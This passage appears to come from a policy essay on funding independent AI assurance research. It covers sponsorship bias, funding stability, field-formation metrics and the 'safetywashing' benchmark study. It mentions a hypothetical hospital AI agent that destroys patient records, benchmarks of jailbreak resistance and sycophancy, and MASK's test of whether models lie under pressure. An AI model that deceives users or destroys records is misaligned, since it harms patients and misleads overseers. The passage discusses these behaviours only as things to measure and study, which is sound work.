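
### What drug research adds

Drug research has much better evidence, because different funders often test the same product. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review of 75 papers, found that company-sponsored studies were 27% more likely than others to report results in the sponsor's favour and 34% more likely to draw favourable conclusions. Differences in study quality, as measured by standard checks, could not explain this.

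*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares psychiatric trials that tested the same combinations of drugs under different sponsors, to rule out the possibility that companies test better drugs or choose weaker ones for comparison. The antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded only by Effexor's maker, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across all the drugs, sponsorship by the maker made a drug look 49% more effective. Most of this effect came from trials going unpublished, and it shrank after medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance.

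The same thing could happen with the hospital's agent. Suppose it deletes a record once in 1,000 tasks, and 20 teams each test it on 1,000 tasks. About seven teams will see no deletions, since 0.999^1000 is about 0.37. If the developer keeps the other 13 from publishing, readers will see seven accurate studies covering 7,000 tasks with no deletions. Using the 3/n rule, they would conclude that the agent deletes a record at most once in about 2,300 tasks, which is less than half the true rate.

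### Three safeguards

The Alignment Project puts its partners' contributions into a *pooled fund*, so no company pays for a particular team or can cancel its grant. Pooling probably helps. According to *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials that companies funded alone and 80% of those with mixed funding, though companies may choose to pay alone for trials of the drugs they are surest of. But donors that sell the same kind of product can still share an interest in the results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft would all lose money if a team showed that no current agent was safe enough to handle hospital records.

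*Selection by a public body* stops companies from picking friendly researchers. It doesn't help if the public body also needs something from the companies, as AISI needs early access to their models. Nothing suggests that AISI has rejected a research proposal for fear of losing that access, but a research council that tests no models would have less reason to do so.

A *right to publish* would let the 13 teams report their deletions but wouldn't require them to, and a team that hopes for more credits might hold back its result for another year of checking. A funder should therefore also require every team to register its test before running it and to post the result within, say, six months.

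Registration has limits too, because a company can still change its product during a study. Meta and a group of academics registered their studies of the 2020 American election in advance, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that Meta introduced 63 undisclosed temporary measures against harmful content while the research was under way. An AI developer could likewise strengthen an agent's safeguards during a test and relax them afterwards. To prevent that, researchers would need access to a fixed version of the model and some way to confirm that it stayed fixed.

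### The case for taking the money

Without OpenAI's contribution, the Alignment Project would have had about a fifth less to spend, and AISI had already found more good proposals than it could fund. OpenAI also has a plausible reason to want outsiders to disagree with it. In its statement, OpenAI argues that independent teams should pursue ideas that would still matter if the methods now dominant at AI companies stop working.

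Researchers who cut ties with companies would also know less. In interviews by Bo and colleagues, academics worried about the neutrality of company research but valued the companies' data from real use and their skilled staff. One argued that companies doing risky research should become more academic. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, among the sternest critics of company influence, oppose a complete separation for similar reasons. A university team that never spoke to a developer could spend a year on a flaw the developer had already fixed.

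These are good arguments for company money in research on general methods, such as statistics for rare failures or better proof checkers, because that research doesn't judge any single company's product. They are much weaker when OpenAI would be paying the team that decides whether a hospital should buy OpenAI's agent. A programme can therefore pay for checks of particular models entirely from public or charitable funds. It can also ask companies to commit money for several rounds before the call opens, so that they can't withhold the next instalment because of an embarrassing result.

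### When public money stops

Cuts to public funding can shrink research and make it less independent. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues studied researchers at 22 American universities whose narrow fields suddenly lost at least 40% of their federal funding. In fields that received any private money, researchers' private funding rose by 29%, which replaced only part of the loss. Researchers affected by the cuts published about 15% fewer papers, and the missing papers tended to be more basic and highly cited. These researchers also became about twice as likely to appear on a patent, and private companies owned more of the new patents. A similar shift would hurt assurance more than most fields, because outsiders need to see a safety method to judge it.

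Events in the United States have since shown that public funding can stop in several ways. In spring 2025 NSF began terminating grants it had already awarded. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* describes messages from Zachary Terrell, who worked at NSF for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting office. In May 2025 he wrote that the White House had just sent him a list of "misinformation related grants that should be terminated".

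That month the White House also proposed to cut NSF's budget by more than half. Congress refused, and Widder argues in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (2026) that the committees that set NSF's budget never stopped defending it. But a steady total did little to protect individual subjects. Widder calculates in *IMHO* (2026) that NSF's research account was the same size in 2026 as in 2024, about $7.2bn, while its six traditional research divisions lost 16%. Social science lost 40%, which matters for research on how AI agents persuade people.

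NSF did not hand out all of this money either. It left $1.4bn undistributed, a fifth of the 2026 research budget, according to reports summarised in UA.News' *Lofgren questions NSF over $1.4 billion for research*. NSF said it had moved the funds to priorities that matched the administration's, which reportedly include AI and quantum computing.

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that Kratsios also promised $5bn for AI in science. That money is for using AI to make discoveries, so an assurance researcher could lose a grant even as spending on AI rises.

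Kratsios also defended a proposed rule that would let political appointees, instead of expert reviewers, choose which projects to fund. A stopgap budget law has blocked the rule, according to *The Topline* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe. That law expires on 11 December, and Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reports that Congress has not agreed on a 2027 budget or on any lasting protection against the rule.

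### "Safety" and "security"

The list of misinformation grants shows how a word in a title can put a project at risk. Britain and the US have renamed their AI safety institutes for related reasons. In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and ministers said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation, and directed the center towards risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Canada and Australia still call theirs AI safety institutes.

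The new name did little harm to technical research in Britain. The Alignment Project opened five months later, and the £120m that AISI won in October 2026 was part of a package for AI security. Ministers can defend spending on "security" to voters who would not pay for "safety", much as defence programmes can attract money that civilian ones can't.

The change matters more for projects that fall between the two words. Suppose the hospital's agent wrongly merges patient files more often when names come from languages with several English spellings. No attacker is involved, so this is hardly a security problem, and a reviewer could easily classify it as bias. But it destroys records, so any serious assurance of the agent would have to measure it. A programme should therefore define its scope by the failure, for example "loss or corruption of records from any cause", which also gives reviewers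 something precise to judge. This wording won't protect a grant from an official who reads the whole proposal, and researchers shouldn't use it to hide what they are studying.

### Making the money last

Even a short gap in funding can cause laboratories to lose staff. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) followed staff in American biomedical laboratories whose main NIH grants expired and were later renewed. In more than a fifth of cases, the new money came over 30 days late. In laboratories with only one such grant, the delay raised by three percentage points, or 40%, the chance that a worker would have no job in the United States. About half of these people seem to have left the country. Students and postdocs were affected most, while professors kept their jobs. Laboratories with several grants lost nobody, but all those grants came from the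 NIH, so the result is stronger evidence for having a second grant than for having a second funder.

Multi-year commitments can make funding steadier, but how much they help depends on who holds the money. The grants that NSF terminated were multi-year commitments. A government that wants its funding to outlast an election can pay the full amount at the start to a university or charity, as long as the contract limits the reasons for taking it back. Where budget rules forbid this, the next best option is a notice period with guaranteed pay for students.

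An endowment would protect the funding further. If investments earn 4% a year after inflation, a fund needs £250m to pay out £10m a year for ever, but only £81m to pay out the same amount for ten years and then close. The ten-year fund suits AI assurance better, since nobody knows what the subject will require in 2040. A permanent endowment makes sense for a few professorships, because their holders can change topic. Neither fund should hold many shares in AI companies, because the researchers' salaries would then depend on the firms they check.

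Countries can also share the cost. Britain, Canada and Australia support the Alignment Project, and a team that would embarrass one government can still win money from the others. But AISI runs the project, and when it decided against a second round, the other countries' support did not produce one. A shared fund needs its own staff and a rule that lets the remaining members continue without the one that started it.

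A programme with several funders is less likely to lose all its funding but more likely to lose some of it. Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of leaving each year. A programme with one funder has a 35% chance of keeping it for ten years. With three equal funders that act independently, the chance that at least one stays is 72%, but the chance that all three stay is only 4%. This is usually a good trade, because a programme that loses a third of its income can finish its PhDs and close its weakest projects.

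Funding from several sources is still unsteady if the funders are likely to leave together. A crash in AI shares could hit an AI company, a philanthropist who made a fortune from AI and a government's tax revenue in the same year. A hospital regulator, an insurer and a research council would be a safer combination, since they want assurance for different reasons. They would also want different reports, so they should agree on one application form and one set of accounts before making the first grant.

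### Early signs of exposure

A programme can gauge its financial risk by comparing the money it has with the money it has promised. If it has funds for 14 months and its newest students have 36 months left, it is relying on a funding decision that someone else has yet to make. Its director can also list the posts that would be lost if the largest funder withdrew. If the simulated hospital's only engineer is on that list, the salary should come from another source now.

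Researchers can see public warning signs of a government funding cut long before anyone announces it. One is a call for proposals that doesn't open on the promised date. Another is a funder that has usually awarded half its budget by the middle of the year but has awarded only a fifth.

Lost independence takes longer to notice, but funders could use Oostrom's method to look for it. They would have teams with and without money from a model's developer run the same test on that model, then compare the results. They should also count the registered tests that have no published result after a year. If most of those tests examined a donor's models, the programme has a problem even if every team says it felt free to publish.

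## Telling whether a field has formed

A field has formed when researchers keep working on a shared set of problems, check one another's results, train successors, and would carry on if the first funder left. A programme can keep its money and its independence for ten years without creating one. If its teams publish good papers and then go back to their old subjects, the next funder will have to pay researchers to switch again.

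### From two people to a discipline

At the end of 1940 Max Delbrück met Salvador Luria, a refugee from Italy who also studied phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Luria later said they were probably the only two people who cared about phages as a route to molecular biology, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993). In 1945 Delbrück started a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory for scientists from different backgrounds, who all used phages as a simple model of life. Johnston, in *Celebrating 60 Years of the Cold Spring Harbor Phage Course*, credits the course with helping to shape molecular biology. Late in 1946 Delbrück accepted a chair at Caltech, and his laboratory there became the phage group's second home.

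In *The development of a scientific specialty*, the sociologist Mullins (1972) traced how the phage group grew into molecular biology. It began as people who only shared an approach, became a network and then a tight cluster with its own students, and ended as a specialty. But Mullins chose a group that succeeded, so a funder can't learn from his history how many other groups had a course and an inspiring leader and still disappeared.

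Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, also looked at failures. They argue that a movement is most likely to succeed when prestigious researchers are unhappy with accepted ideas, recruits can get jobs and money, supporters have places to meet, and the work appeals to people outside the group. Public money can pay for jobs and meetings, but it can't make prestigious researchers unhappy with accepted ideas. AI assurance already has supporters like that, such as Yoshua Bengio, so grants are probably better spent on jobs and meeting places.

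### A network of co-authors

In 2009 Luís Bettencourt, David Kaiser and Jasleen Kaur mapped co-authorship in eight fields. As the fields matured, small separate groups joined into one large component, in which a chain of joint papers connects almost every author to every other. Bettencourt and Kaiser repeated the analysis on nine fields in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (2015).

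Suppose a programme funds four teams, A to D, with three researchers each. Each researcher has written a paper with both teammates and nobody else, so there are 12 links between researchers, and the largest component is one team. Then one member of A writes a paper with one member of B, and later B does the same with C, and C with D.

| | Links | Average co-authors per person | Largest component |
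|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12 | 2.0 | 3 of 12 people (25%) |
| After A and B write together | 13 | 2.2 | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| After B and C write together | 14 | 2.3 | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| After C and D write together | 15 | 2.5 | 12 of 12 (100%) |

Three papers were enough to connect everyone. If each team had instead written ten more papers on its own, the programme's publication count would have risen sharply, but the largest component would have stayed at 25%.

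The network may also be fragile. If one member of B wrote both of the group's outside papers and then left for a company, 11 people would remain and the largest component would shrink to the six in C and D. A funder should therefore recalculate the figure without the best-connected people.

Bettencourt and colleagues also measured how quickly links accumulate. If a field has N authors and E links, then

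E = E₀ × N^α,

where E₀ and α are constants for that field. When α is 1, links grow only as fast as authors. A field that doubles from 100 authors to 200 would go from, say, 150 links to 300. If α is 1.3, it would reach about 370, so the average author has more collaborators than before. In the 2009 study most fields had an α between 1.05 and 1.38. The exception was cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can happen at room temperature, where α was about 1.

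The studies include only one failed field, which is weak evidence that the measure can predict failure. They also show no consistent headcount at which a field forms. The small groups joined up at 171 authors in quantum computing, 915 in string theory and 6,285 in sustainability science, so a funder can infer little from the rough count of 600 technical AI safety workers about whether a field has formed.

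The measure is also easy to distort. A single report with 100 authors would connect most of a small field, and a funder could produce links by demanding joint papers. A sensible count would leave out papers with more than ten authors and include only work that tests a claim about safety, since many AI researchers have already written together on other subjects. A reasonable target might be for half of all authors to belong to the largest component by year five, and for a third to still belong to it after the five best-connected people are removed.

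### Targets to set before the first grant

Co-authorship can't show whether anyone teaches the subject or uses its results. The targets below are for a programme of about 60 grants. The numbers are judgements, and another funder might reasonably choose different ones, but it should write them down before it awards any money, because almost any number can be presented as a success afterwards.

| What to count | Possible target |
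|---|---|
| Newcomers who still spend at least half their research time on assurance three years after their grant ends | Half of them |
| Groups that enter a shared competition or use a shared set of problems | 15, including five without the programme's money |
| Yearly university courses, and permanent posts that universities pay for themselves | 10 of each by year five |
| Main results that a separate team can reproduce | 7 out of 10 chosen at random |
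| Decisions by developers or regulators that a result changed | 5 by year five |

Some of these targets are imprecise because they count so few people. If 15 of 30 newcomers stay, the 95% confidence interval for the retention rate is about 32% to 68%, so a funder shouldn't close a programme because only 13 stayed. Retention also takes years to measure. Alignment Project grants that started in 2026 can last two years, so AISI could not count who stayed until about 2031.

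Competitions give an earlier signal. Researchers who verify neural networks have had one for years, and so have those who verify ordinary programs. *VerifyThis 2019* (Dross, Furia and colleagues, 2020) describes the eighth round of a program verification contest, in which 13 teams spent two days on three problems too hard for fully automatic tools. The organisers had trouble comparing teams that used very different methods. They would have the same trouble comparing an interpretability group with a group that writes safety cases, so a broad programme probably needs several contests.

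Replication is the target that a funder can most easily pay for. It could set aside perhaps £20,000 to repeat each of ten results, chosen by lot after publication so that no team knows in advance whether someone will repeat its work. Use of the research is the easiest target to exaggerate, because a developer can cite a paper without changing anything. Use should count only if someone can name a decision that the research affected, such as a regulator's refusal to approve a hospital's AI agent after a funded test showed that it overwrote records.

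### What the grants caused

Even if the field meets every target, the grants may not be the reason. The number of technical safety researchers was already growing by about a fifth each year, so some newcomers would have joined without them.

Funders can get a better estimate by comparing applicants who narrowly won with applicants who narrowly lost, a method called *regression discontinuity*. Suppose reviewers score proposals out of 100 and fund those above 70. A team with 71 is probably no better than a team with 69, so a large difference between such teams three years later is likely to come from the grant:

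effect = average outcome just above the line − average outcome just below it.

The Alignment Project funded 60 of the 101 teams on its shortlist. Suppose 15 teams on each side of the line are close enough to compare, and that nine of the winners (60%) and six of the losers (40%) are still working on alignment. The estimated effect is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.6 × 0.4/15 + 0.4 × 0.6/15) ≈ 0.18.

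The 95% range is about two standard errors either way, so the grants might have raised the share who stayed by as much as 55 points or lowered it by as much as 15. Using all 101 teams would cut the margin from 35 points to about 20. But it would also compare the best proposals on the shortlist with the worst, and the best teams might have stayed even without a grant.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 60% and 40%, a funder needs about 95 teams on each side of the funding line. With 15 teams a side in each round, that would take more than six rounds. Several funders could reach that number sooner by pooling their results, if they scored proposals in the same way and asked the same follow-up questions. Funders can use the application form to ask for permission to contact applicants in three years and again in six, at almost no cost.

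This method measures the effect of a grant on a borderline applicant, which is useful for deciding whether to enlarge the budget, because a larger budget would fund the teams just below the line. It is much less useful for measuring the programme's effect on everyone. If a winner builds a simulated hospital and the losers use it too, the difference between them shrinks even though the grant did more good. AISI's researchers also spent four weeks helping every shortlisted team, including the losers, so any benefit from that help would not show up in the comparison.

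### Safety research that tracks capability

A programme could also meet most of its targets with research that mainly makes AI more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how often the field's own standard tests, or benchmarks, allow this. The title is the paper's term for presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety.

They took 26 chat models and 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. From these they calculated one capability score per model, using the weighted sum of test results that best separates the models. It accounted for about 71% of the variation between them. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. When no models tie, the formula is

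ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, then Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising very capable models) | 89% |
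| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives replies that people would prefer | 79% |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resists attempts to get round its safeguards | −28% to −43% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

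Because the capability score accounts for about 71% of the variation, a typical capability test should correlate with it at roughly 84%, the square root of 0.71. ETHICS therefore correlated with capability about as closely as a typical capability test would. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. They name relabelling in grant applications as one cause.

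A measure can mislead in this way even when its purpose sounds unrelated to capability. Suppose the hospital wants an agent that knows when it is unsure whether two files belong to the same patient. Model A is 60% confident and right 60% of the time, so its confidence is exactly what it should be. Model B is 99% confident and right 95% of the time, so it is overconfident. A common measure called the Brier score, on which lower is better, can be written as

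(accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

Model A scores 0.24 and model B scores about 0.05. B's score is much better because B is more accurate, although only A's confidence matches its accuracy. Ren and colleagues recommend using only the first part of the formula, which gives A a perfect score of zero.

The correlations alone are weak grounds for judging any one benchmark. A high correlation doesn't make an improvement worthless, since the hospital would still prefer model B, which makes fewer mistakes. Ren and colleagues argue that developers will probably deliver that improvement anyway, so safety researchers should work on problems that better models won't solve. They acknowledge that a low correlation also proves little, because a benchmark that scored models at random would have one too. The estimates are also imprecise because they come from only 26 models. The paper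 treats correlations below 40% as low, but a measured 40% from 26 independent models is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to nearly 70%. Many of the models came from the same few families, which makes the estimates even less certain.

Ren and several of the same colleagues later tried to build a benchmark that separates the two. Their 2025 test, MASK, checks what a model believes and then whether it will lie about it under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

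A simpler test for a grant portfolio is to repeat each team's main experiment on a newer model. Suppose an old agent destroys eight records per 1,000 tasks, and a funded method reduces this to four. A newer agent destroys three without the method. If adding the method reduces that to one, it still provides something the better model lacks. If the number stays at three, the developer's progress has made the method redundant. A funder could require this check a year after each grant ends, and worry if more than a fifth of its spending went to methods that no longer helped.

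The check doesn't work for proofs, tamper-proof sensors or statistical methods, because they have no score to compare. Reviewers have to catch relabelling in these areas before they award the grant.

### The Verified Software Initiative

Formal verification of software is a rare field that can be compared with targets its founders published in advance. In *The Verifying Compiler* (2003), the computer scientist Tony Hoare proposed a compiler that would check that a program is correct before anyone runs it. His test of success was that the compiler would check millions of lines of open-source software and then become a standard part of a widely used set of programming tools.

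*Verified software* (Hoare and Misra, 2005) turned this into a plan for over 1,000 person-years of work in three five-year phases, with the goal of a public collection of a million lines of verified code. It proposed measuring progress by the number of lines verified, the size of the largest verified module and how much the proofs established, from the absence of particular errors to complete correctness. *The Verified Software Initiative* (Hoare, Misra and colleagues, 2007) gave the project fifteen years to produce a comprehensive theory of programming, a coherent set of tools and a collection of realistic verified programs.

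That deadline passed in 2022 with the main promise unmet. Chapman, Dross and colleagues (2024) write in *Co-Developing Programs and Their Proof of Correctness* that people still see program verification as a niche activity for the most critical projects. Some of these researchers work for a company that sells verification tools, so they had little reason to play down verification's success. The tools had not become one coherent set either. Shankar (2022) was still describing efforts to create a shared "ecosystem" for them in *The Verified Software Programme*.

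The field itself did much better. *Verification Challenges* (Woodcock, 2019) lists about 50 organisations that used formal methods in 2019, including Amazon, Apple, Airbus and Intel, compared with nine examples from 2002. The earlier list was incomplete and Woodcock helped lead the British part of the project, so the real growth was probably smaller. Researchers had also held 11 working conferences, and groups in several countries had tried their tools on the same problem, an electronic purse called Mondex. In 1996 its designers had thought it too expensive to check their long handwritten proofs by machine. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023) treated the feasibility of formal verification as settled and asked about its practical costs.

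The initiative isn't responsible for all of this. Chapman and colleagues describe a British air traffic control system that has more than 200,000 lines of code and entered service in 2011 with proofs that certain errors would not occur while it ran. Its programming language, SPARK, dates from 1987.

Public money paid for little of the initiative itself. *The Challenge of Software Verification* (Shankar, 2005) records that a US government programme funded the planning workshops through NSF, and NSF grants also supported the 2007 manifesto. The British committee that chose the challenge had ruled out any discussion of funding. In the manifesto, Hoare and colleagues complained that no agency had committed to steady support, and they expected a shortage of skilled staff to hold back the early years. Microsoft supplied some of the most important pieces, including Z3, a program that automatically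 solves many of the logical problems a proof requires. Governments paid for related work through separate programmes such as DARPA's HACMS. Woodcock's lesson about funding is that a project like this needs champions for whom it is "their day job".

In 2022, a funder judging the initiative only by its technical goal would have called it a failure, even though there was by then a working field with competitions, employers and shared problems. A programme should set separate targets for its technical goal and for building the field, because judging by one or the other leads to different decisions. Claude's proofs for 123 open-source libraries are near the bottom of Hoare and Misra's scale, but they come much closer to Hoare's original goal of checking open-source software in bulk. Rocq, the tool that checked the proofs, was already on Hoare and Misra's list of mature tools in 2005 under its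 old name, Coq.
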